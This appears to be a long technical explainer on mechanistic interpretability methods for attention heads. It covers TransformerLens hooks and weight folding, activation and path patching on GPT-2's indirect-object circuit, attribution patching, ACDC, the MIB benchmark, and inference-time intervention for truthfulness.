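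Nanda wrote his own transformer, HookedTransformer, and loaded the weights of Hugging Face's models into it rather than attaching hooks to those models. One implementation covers many GPT-style models, with settings for the differences between them. Each attention matrix has a separate head axis, so W_Q for all of GPT-2 small has shape 12 × 12 × 768 × 64 (layer, head, width, head width). Users can usually run code written for one model on another by changing the model name. However, the implementation is hard to read because it has branches for every variation, and someone has to add each new architecture by hand.

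The model's code passes each important activation through a HookPoint, which TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes as an identity module, meaning that it returns its input unchanged. Because a HookPoint is a module, ordinary PyTorch hooks work on it and can reach every head's queries, scores before softmax and output. Each HookPoint has a fixed name, such as blocks.5.attn.hook_z for the head outputs of layer 5.

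The run_with_cache function reads activations. It returns the logits together with a dictionary of everything that passed through a hook point:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
z = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_z"]    # [1, 10, 12, 64]
head_3 = z[:, :, 3, :]               # [1, 10, 64]
```

Unlike Garcon, it saves everything unless the user passes a list of names or a filter. This is convenient for GPT-2 small and a short text but can exhaust memory with larger models. The user can also stop the run after a given layer, which saves computation if only early layers matter.

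Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as maintainer in 2024. He wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the new version number mostly marked a promise of stability. Earlier releases had renamed parts of the interface without warning, so code for version 1.0 could fail on version 1.17. He also split a file of nearly 3,000 lines into one file per component, without changing how users called them. By then, the reimplementation had become a burden. Users often complained that the library did not support the model they needed, and contributors had trouble making sure that a new model's logits matched Hugging Face's. The tests ran only the smaller models of each family, which left out Llama, whose smallest model had 7 billion weights. Version 3 wraps Hugging Face's models instead of reimplementing them.

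### Silencing one head

The function for editing is run_with_hooks, which attaches one or more hooks for a single run. Silencing head 3 of layer 5 in a ten-token text takes a few lines:

```python
tokens = model.to_tokens(text, prepend_bos=False)    # [1, 10]

def silence(z, hook):        # z: [1, 10, 12, 64]
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0        # sets a [1, 10, 64] block to zero
    return z                 # [1, 10, 12, 64]

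logits = model.run_with_hooks(                       # [1, 10, 50257]
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", silence)],
)
```

The first line turns the text into one row of ten token numbers. Layer 5 then computes its head outputs, and the hook point passes them to the function `silence` as an array with axes for text, position, head and head width. The second line of the function sets head 3's output to zero at every position. The layer multiplies the edited array by `W_O` and adds up the heads, giving an output of shape `[1, 10, 768]`. Finally, the model returns 50,257 logits at each position, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

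Setting z[:, 6, 3, :] = 0 silences the head only at position 6. The hook name gives the layer and component, and the brackets give the position and head, so users don't have to calculate an offset. Without prepend_bos=False, the library would put a special start token before the text, because heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. This would shift every other token by one, and the edit at position 6 would apply to the token before the intended one.

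The TransformerLens demo notebook silences a head in layer 0 on a 33-token sentence. The average loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls to less than a quarter of what it was. This test doesn't measure how much the head matters on other text. The notebook's explanation also refers to head 7 while the code silences head 8, a small mistake of a kind that named hook points don't prevent.

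The notebook's hook zeroes the head's value vectors rather than its output. Doing this at all positions has the same effect as zeroing the output, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. The two edits differ at a single position. Zeroing the value at position 6 removes what every position receives from position 6, while zeroing the head output there removes what position 6 receives from all the others.

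### hook_z and hook_result

In TransformerLens, the head output is at hook_z and the head contribution is at hook_result. For a full-length text of 1,024 tokens in 32-bit numbers, the sizes per layer of GPT-2 small are

| Hook point | Shape | Memory per layer |
|---|---|---|
| hook_z | [1, 1024, 12, 64] | about 3 MB |
| hook_result | [1, 1024, 12, 768] | about 38 MB |

The second array is 12 times larger because each head's 64 numbers become 768. Across all 12 layers, it takes up about 450 MB for one text, nearly as much as the model's weights. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a head width of 128, it would be 32 times larger.

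An ordinary run doesn't compute this array, because one matrix multiplication turns the joined head outputs directly into the layer's total. To provide hook_result, the library has to compute the heads' contributions separately, hold them all in memory and then add them up, so it does this only if the user turns on a setting called use_attn_result. Users who only want to read a head's contribution can leave the setting off, save hook_z and multiply that head's output by its slice of W_O afterwards.

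For editing, the difference between hook_z and hook_result depends on the replacement. Zeroing a head has the same effect at either hook. But an edit at hook_z can only produce contributions within the 64-dimensional subspace that the head's slice of W_O can write to, while an edit at hook_result can insert any 768-number vector, including one the head could never produce.

### Folding and centring the weights

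By default, HookedTransformer also changes the weights it loads. Most of the changes concern layer normalisation, the version of Norm that GPT-2 uses. For a residual vector x with n entries, it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = \hat{x} \odot g + b$$

where x̄ is the mean of the entries, σ their standard deviation, g a learned gain for each entry and b a learned bias. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A weight matrix W with bias c always follows, and one can combine the two steps:

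$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W + c \;=\; \hat{x}\,\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W}_{W'} \;+\; \underbrace{c + b\,W}_{c'}$$

Folding means storing W′ and c′ in place of W and c, and dropping g and b. Only the centring and the division by σ remain as a separate step. The division can't go into a fixed matrix because σ is different for every text and position.

Centring relies on the subtraction of the mean. If a head adds the same number to all 768 entries of the residual stream, the next normalisation takes it out again. The library's own notes, *further comments*, use this to remove the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream:

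$$W_O \leftarrow W_O - \tfrac{1}{n}\,W_O\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Here **1** is a column of n ones, so the formula subtracts each row's average from that row of W_O. The average of each column can be subtracted from matrices that read from the stream, because the entries of x̂ always sum to zero. The library also subtracts each row's average over the vocabulary from that row of the output matrix W_U, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit moves by the same amount.

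The value biases are the last thing to move. Because their effect is the same for every text, the library sets them to zero and adds the combined constant to the bias of the layer:

$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h\, W_O^h$$

In exact arithmetic, the four changes have these effects:

| Change | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the gain and bias | Queries, keys, values, patterns, logits | The normalised vector before each weight matrix |
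| Centre the writing weights | Patterns, head outputs, logits | Residual stream and head contributions, which lose their mean |
| Centre the output matrix | Probabilities, loss, differences between logits | The logits themselves |
| Fold the value biases | Patterns, each layer's total output, logits | Values, head outputs and contributions of single heads |

Centring does not suit Llama and the many other models that use RMS normalisation, which divides by the vector's size without first subtracting the mean. Removing the mean would change these models' results, but folding the gain still works. The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* says to turn centring off for such models.

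These guarantees apply only to a model that runs without edits. Zeroing a head in the original GPT-2 also removes its value bias, but in the processed model that constant belongs to the layer, so the same code leaves it in place. The results can differ even though the unedited models make the same predictions. Replacing the head's output with its average avoids the problem, because the constant is part of the average in the original model and the layer adds it separately in the processed one, so the total is the same. A researcher who wants the original weights can load the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.

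### Attributing logits to heads

The processing makes it easier to say how much each head adds directly to a prediction. The last residual vector is a sum of the embedding, the biases, all head contributions and all MLP outputs. After folding and centring, the logit for token t is

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{c} c \cdot u_t + \mathrm{const}_t$$

where c runs over the terms of that sum and u_t is the column of the processed output matrix for token t. A head's share is its contribution's dot product with u_t, divided by σ. This is direct logit attribution.

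Using the column from the original matrix without the gain would give each of the 768 entries the wrong weight. Without centring, a head's attribution score could include a mean that normalisation then subtracts, or an equal increase in all 50,257 logits, which changes no probability. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that attribution code written for processed weights gives wrong results on raw ones.

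A head's share of the logit can still differ from the drop in the logit when the head is removed from the final sum, because σ also depends on the head. Suppose a head's dot product with u_t is 2, everything else adds up to 6, and σ is 2. The logit is 4 and the head's share is 1. If σ falls to 1.8 without the head, the logit becomes 6 / 1.8, or about 3.33, a drop of only 0.67. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared the share and the drop for the heads of GPT-2 small and found that they differed, but that the difference disappeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

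Neither number includes a head's effect through later layers, so a previous-token head may get a share near zero even if the model can't continue a repeated name without it.

### Hooks left attached and tensors changed in place

A hook stays on the model until something removes it. The run_with_hooks function removes its hooks when the run ends, but the demo notebook warns that an error inside a hook can prevent this cleanup. Head 3 is then still silenced in the next run, which was meant to be the unedited baseline. Comparing that run with another silenced run gives a difference of zero, so the head appears to do nothing.

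Hooks that a user attaches with add_hook are riskier because running the same notebook cell twice attaches the function twice, so a hook meant to halve a head's output reduces it to a quarter. TransformerLens offers a "with model.hooks(...)" block that detaches its hooks when it ends, and a reset function that removes all hooks except those marked as permanent. A user can easily check for leftover hooks by rerunning the baseline after the experiment, which should give the same loss as before.

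The other common error comes from the way PyTorch stores tensors. An assignment such as z[:, :, 3, :] = 0 overwrites the numbers in memory, so the edit takes effect even if the hook returns nothing. A function that was only supposed to read can therefore change the model, for example by dividing z by its length in place before recording it. Slices cause a similar problem, because a slice is a view of the same memory rather than a copy:

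```python
saved = {}

def save_then_silence(z, hook):
    saved["head_3"] = z[:, :, 3, :].clone()
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z
```

Without .clone(), the saved tensor would contain only zeros by the time anyone looked at it.

According to comments in TransformerLens' *ActivationCache.py*, the code for saved activations, mixing up indexes and dimensions is the biggest source of bugs. The expression [:, :, 3, :] selects head 3 in hook_z, where the head is the third axis. In an attention pattern the head is the second axis, so the same expression selects the row for position 3 in all twelve heads. If the text has at least four tokens, PyTorch gives no error when an edit uses this expression on the wrong axis.

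## Patching heads at chosen token positions, 2022–2025

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and identified the token positions where those heads act. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word names the person who receives something.

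They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that are each one token long. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

If a head raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because it detects that some name should come next, the logit difference stays the same. Accuracy would miss any effect too small to change which name has the higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere, because it is exponential in the logits.

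### One head at one position

The example has 14 tokens. "Mary" is at position 1, "John" at 3 and again at 9, and the final "to" at 13. For activation patching, one can corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts have the same length and differ only at position 9, so every other position has an exact counterpart.

The code below copies the output of layer 9, head 9 (written 9.9) at the final position from the clean run into the corrupted one. Both prompts are already token numbers, without a start token:

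```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(z, hook):              # z: [1, 14, 12, 64]
    z[:, 13, 9, :] = cache[hook.name][:, 13, 9, :]
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", patch)],
)
```

Suppose, to take invented figures, that Mary's logit minus John's is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The restored share of the effect is

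$$\frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.6$$

So this one patch restores 60% of the effect. The percentages for individual heads can add up to more than 100, because when an early head sends its information through a later one, patching either restores the same information. A percentage can also be negative, when the patch makes the right answer less likely.

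Patching the whole residual stream at one position gives a coarser map. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda did this with two nearly identical prompts. In early layers, only a patch at the second "John" restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moved to the final token. Patches at tokens before the second "John" had no effect because those tokens and their activations are the same in both prompts.

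A patch can also restore an answer for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore counts a patch's effect only if it is larger than the effects of two controls. The first control patches the same heads at the same positions from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

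### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the head. If changing head 8.6 lowers the logit difference, the head might write to the logits itself, or it might only alter where head 9.9 attends. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. To test the route from 8.6 to the query of 9.9, both at the final position, they would make four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
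2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and "John", and save the output of 8.6.
3. Run the original prompt with 8.6 set to its output from step 2 and all other heads held at their outputs from step 1. Save the query that 9.9 would compute from this input.
4. Run the original prompt with that query as the only edit, and measure the logit difference.

The model recomputes its MLPs in step 3, so the route can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. In step 4, everything after head 9.9 runs normally. A large drop in the logit difference means the model relies on head 8.6's effect on the query of head 9.9.

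Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible circuits that only path patching can distinguish. In the first, head A affects the output entirely through head B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A and B one at a time gives the same results for both circuits, but path patching can test the direct route from A to the output, which exists only in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the method from single routes to arbitrary sets of routes.

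### The heads that find "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first testing the direct route from each head to the logits at the final position. Replacing the signal from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the residual vectors of name tokens through each head's OV circuit and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads the name movers.

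They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and after that for heads that supply those heads with values. The resulting circuit has seven groups, shown here with the positions from the example:

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 4, "went" | 3, first "John" | Records which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | 9, second "John" | 3, first "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
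| Induction | 5.8, 5.9 and two others | 9, second "John" | 4, "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 13, final "to" | 9, second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 13, final "to" | 1, "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 13, final "to" | 1, "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
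| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | 13, final "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers fail |

The induction heads use the mechanism described earlier, but here their output gives later heads the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues did not know why the negative name movers exist, but suspected that such heads limit the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

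The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position. To measure each effect separately, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed one and preserved the other. Before patching, the logit difference in this test was 3.55. With unrelated names in the same positions, it fell to 2.45. With the original repeated name but the two earlier names in swapped positions, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong answer. Position therefore matters more than the name. The same head outputs carry both kinds of information, and the researchers separated them by varying the prompts, without editing a subspace.

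### The circuit's own tests

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head and position outside it with averages, but left the MLPs intact. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. They used the term "faithfulness" for how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out heads that the model would use if others failed. For completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F:

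$$\mathrm{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

Removing random sets or whole groups of heads gave small scores. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Evidently, components outside the 26 heads can produce much of the logit difference when certain heads among the 26 are missing.

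To test whether the circuit was minimal, they checked whether each head made a difference once some set of other heads had been removed. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in at least one such test, though several barely reached that threshold.

A smaller circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. It had 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the larger circuit did. But when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the small circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it still had its backup heads.

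Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence contained "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

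### How the replacement changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues first tried setting heads' outputs to zero but found the results noisy, and suggested that later layers might rely on a head's average output as a constant. They then replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which was one of the facts they wanted to remove. They also took a separate average for each template, since the words at a given position differ between templates.

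An invented head shows how much the choice can matter. Say it adds 5 to Mary's lead over John on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, for an average of 4, and Mary's total lead on the clean prompt is 6. With other effects ignored, the three common replacements give

| Replacement | Lead after ablation | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 83% |
| Average over both prompts | 5 | 17% |
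| Value from the corrupted prompt (resampled) | 4 | 33% |

Replacing the head's output with zero makes the head look indispensable, mostly because this removes a constant preference for "Mary" that has nothing to do with who gave the drink. Replacing it with the average or a resampled value preserves that preference. These two replacements give different results because the resampled value comes from the corrupted prompt and contains evidence for the wrong name, while the average contains evidence for neither. A resampled value also has the advantage that the model actually produced it. An average may never occur as an output, for example if a head always writes either +1 or −1 and the average is 0.

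How the prompt is corrupted has similar effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda) compares replacing the second "John" with "Mary" to adding random noise to its embedding. It counts a head as detected if its patching effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the model's performance, although it normally helps by flagging the repeated name. The noise seems to have disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. The name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name in clean prompts, but with noise they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full effect after a name swap but only 49% of it after noise.

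The choice of measure can also cause a head to be missed. After the swap, the right name's probability was only about 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and was missed, although measuring the logit difference revealed it.

The choice of which token to corrupt caused the biggest omission. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every variant of the test found all three. Name movers copy the value of a name, so they are easiest to detect when the original and corrupted prompts contain different names. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing one narrow detail at a time while searching for heads, then testing the finished circuit on prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

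### Self-repair

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had barely mattered before now wrote the right name to the output. The negative name movers became less negative, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help. The researchers labelled eight of the newly active heads backup name movers. Four closely resembled ordinary name movers, and the others behaved in various ways, including copying both names. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to failures, but they didn't test this.

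An ablation score therefore measures a head's contribution minus the amount the rest of the model compensates for. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and later heads make up 70% of that when it is removed, the proportion in the measurement cited earlier. Ablating the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. If later heads compensated completely, the score would be zero even though the head contributes in every normal run.

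Path patching measures a head's direct effect on the logits while holding the other heads fixed, so they cannot compensate. If the direct effect is large but the ablation score is small, self-repair is a likely explanation. Researchers can also check for self-repair by ablating suspected backup heads along with the original head, though they have to guess which heads act as backups. The final normalisation can also offset some of the loss.

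Patching several heads together can also reveal heads whose individual effects are modest. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) used prompts whose worked examples had misleading labels and patched in head outputs from prompts with correct labels. The best of Pythia-1B's 128 heads restored 16.7% of the gap, while the top four together restored 87.6%. No single head was necessary, so a search by ablation alone could easily have missed the group.

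### A gradient instead of thousands of runs

Testing each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 patched runs. Nanda developed attribution patching while at Anthropic to estimate all these effects at once. If a is an activation and m the measure of the output, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$m(a_{\mathrm{clean}}) - m(a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}) \;\approx\; \big(a_{\mathrm{clean}} - a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

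The formula takes the slope of the output at the corrupted activation and extends it in a straight line to the clean one. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every head, position and neuron. Since a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the total is roughly four forward passes. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for the GPT-2 XL example. Replacing the clean activation with zero and m with the loss gives the slope in Michel and colleagues' head score, apart from its sign.

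The linear approximation works reasonably well for small changes, such as patching a single head's output. Nanda found it poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes too much at once. It is also unreliable for queries and keys, even when the patch is small in scope, because softmax is nearly flat where one position gets almost all the attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 10, so that the higher-scoring token has a weight of 0.99995. If a patch to the query reverses the gap to −2, that weight falls to 0.12. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.0005, which is about 1,600 times too small.

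Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, fixed this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. They recommend attribution patching as a filter before exact patching, and show how to bound the probability that it has missed something important. In this workflow, an inflated score adds one extra run, but a head that wrongly scores near zero may never be tested exactly.

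*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same approximation to connections between components. The estimates correlated weakly with exact patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. The ranking was still good enough to find circuits better than the existing automated methods did.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) attributes most of the error to the curved response of the rest of the network. Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference between the two activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, corrects the leading error and takes one extra backward pass. The size of this term divided by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. For instance, a correction of −1 changes an estimate of 2 to 1 and gives a score of 0.5. A score near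 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Corrections based only on the curvature at the patched component did badly because that curvature was almost unrelated to the whole network's response. Correcting only the heads with poor reliability scores saves effort.

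### ACDC

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The earlier head in each pair can affect the later one's query, key or value, which makes 28,512 possible connections before counting MLPs. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search through these connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works from the output back towards the input. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted run and measures the change in the output. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the connection cut for the rest of the search; otherwise, it restores the connection.

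ACDC leaves earlier cuts in place, so it tests each new cut on the circuit found so far, not on the full model. If two heads are backups for each other, so that either can do a job alone, cutting the first changes little and ACDC discards it. ACDC then keeps the second, because the circuit can't do the job without it. The finished circuit can do the task but contains only one of the two heads, and the order of the tests determines which.

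ACDC needs a run for almost every connection, while attribution patching needs three passes in total but doesn't always work. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close nested parentheses, first tried attribution patching on connections, but this didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits. The study then used activation patching instead and required a circuit to recover 90% of the model's performance.

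### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These methods were hard to compare because each came with its own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual versions for patching. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit results for a private test set, which for IOI contains names they haven't seen.

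To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual prompt. With m for the logit difference, N for the full model and ∅ for a model in which every component has been replaced, the faithfulness of circuit C is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Any method can score well if its circuit includes nearly the whole model. The benchmark therefore tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and averages the distance between f and 1 over them, with 0 being the best score. A second score averages f itself, so methods score higher when they find components that help with the task. The distance score also depends on finding components that hurt performance, since they are part of how the model behaves.

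| Method (distance from the full model) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same, averaging gradients over five inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
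| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The variant in the fourth row, which did best overall, moves the input from one prompt to the other in five steps and averages the gradients, so it relies less on the gradient at any single point. Whole heads and MLPs did much worse than connections, partly because the scoring counts a head as every connection that leaves it, so a circuit made of heads reaches its size limit quickly.

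Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching was worse than its own approximation at finding whole circuits in Qwen. They had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow, and they note that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are cut together. In a small model they trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than chance. These results don't make exact patching a worse way to measure the effect of a single patch.

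The choice of replacement activations also affected scores here. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average activations. The benchmark uses counterfactual activations to grade circuits, which favours methods that do the same. In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

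A good score shows that the components are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not what each one does. To work that out, Wang and colleagues needed attention patterns, copying tests and specially altered sentences. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this step still largely requires human analysis.

### The same circuit on other prompts

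Averages over a task can hide large differences between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found separate circuits in GPT-2 for individual sentences testing subject-verb agreement, then swapped the circuits between sentences. On a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and", another sentence's circuit still pushed the model towards the right verb form, though the score fell from 0.34 to 0.26. When the other sentence used the "senators" circuit, its score fell from 0.07 to −0.22, meaning the circuit pushed the model towards the wrong form. One pair of sentences doesn't show how common such reversals are.

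Some heads remain important across different prompts. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta et al., 2026) examines cues that lead a model to abandon a correct multiple-choice answer for the letter the cue suggests. Gupta and colleagues repeated the search for the responsible heads, leaving out one kind of cue each time. In the Llama model, heads 15.8 and 17.24 ranked highest every time.

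*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) patched the heads in a band of middle layers one at a time and found that the important heads had different layer and head numbers in each model family. In Qwen-14B, the effect was also spread over many more heads.

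## Editing a direction inside a head, 2023–2025

Patching a whole head replaces all the information it carries, which in an S-inhibition head is both a name and that name's position in the prompt. From 2023 on, researchers also edited single directions in a head's activations and left the rest unchanged. Some added a fixed vector along a direction to steer the model. Others swapped the value along a direction between two prompts to test what that direction encodes.

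### Adding a vector to chosen heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B answer questions more truthfully. The model, from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head output has 128 numbers. Their test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It supplies true and false answers to each question, which gives 5,918 question-answer pairs. The method, ITI for short, has four steps:

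1. Run the model on every pair and save each head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe, here a linear classifier that predicts from the 128 numbers whether the answer is true.
3. Test the probes on pairs held back from training and keep the K heads with the most accurate ones.
4. While the model writes an answer, push the output of each kept head along a "truthful" direction at every new token.

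Many probes did no better than chance. The best, for a head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time. The edit to a kept head is

$$\tilde z^h = z^h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where θ_h is the direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. After trying a range of values, Li and colleagues settled on 48 of the 1,024 heads and α = 15. At that setting each chosen head moves 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

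Setting θ_h to the direction from the average false answer to the average true one raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%. The direction the probe learned is the more obvious choice and best separates true answers from false ones, but it raised the score only to 34.8%. A random direction gave 31.2%.

That main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would get a perfect score on truthfulness alone. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers. Li and colleagues checked some answers themselves and found that the graders slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

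| Model | True × informative | True | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The LLaMA row comes from a stricter test that used only 5% of the questions to find the heads and directions. In that test, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, better than ITI, and combining the two scored 51.4%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 25.7% to 25.9%.

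The last column shows the damage to ordinary text prediction. For Vicuna, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about half. Vicuna's share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the first score by the second, fell from about 93% to 84%. As α increased, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain α the combined score fell.

With heads and directions from TruthfulQA, the edit also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other datasets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (a set of Google search queries), from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects), and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

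### Chosen heads or the whole residual stream

Li and colleagues argued that editing a few heads disturbs the model less than editing the residual stream, but their experiment compared editing chosen heads with editing all heads. The best score from editing all heads was 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for the chosen heads. When they selected the same number of individual entries from across all heads, instead of selecting whole heads, the score was 39.2% and the loss on ordinary text nearly doubled, to 4.01.

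A head edit of this kind is also an edit to the residual stream. Multiplying the shifted head outputs by their slices of the output matrix gives

$$\sum_h \tilde z^h W_O^h = \sum_h z^h W_O^h + \underbrace{\alpha \sum_h \sigma_h\,\theta_h W_O^h}_{\text{same vector for every text}}$$

with θ_h set to zero for heads outside the selection. Each layer therefore adds one constant vector, whether it contains one chosen head or ten. Li and colleagues point out that one can store this vector in the layer's output bias, after which the edit costs no extra computation. Choosing heads does not change where the vector enters the model, only which vector it is.

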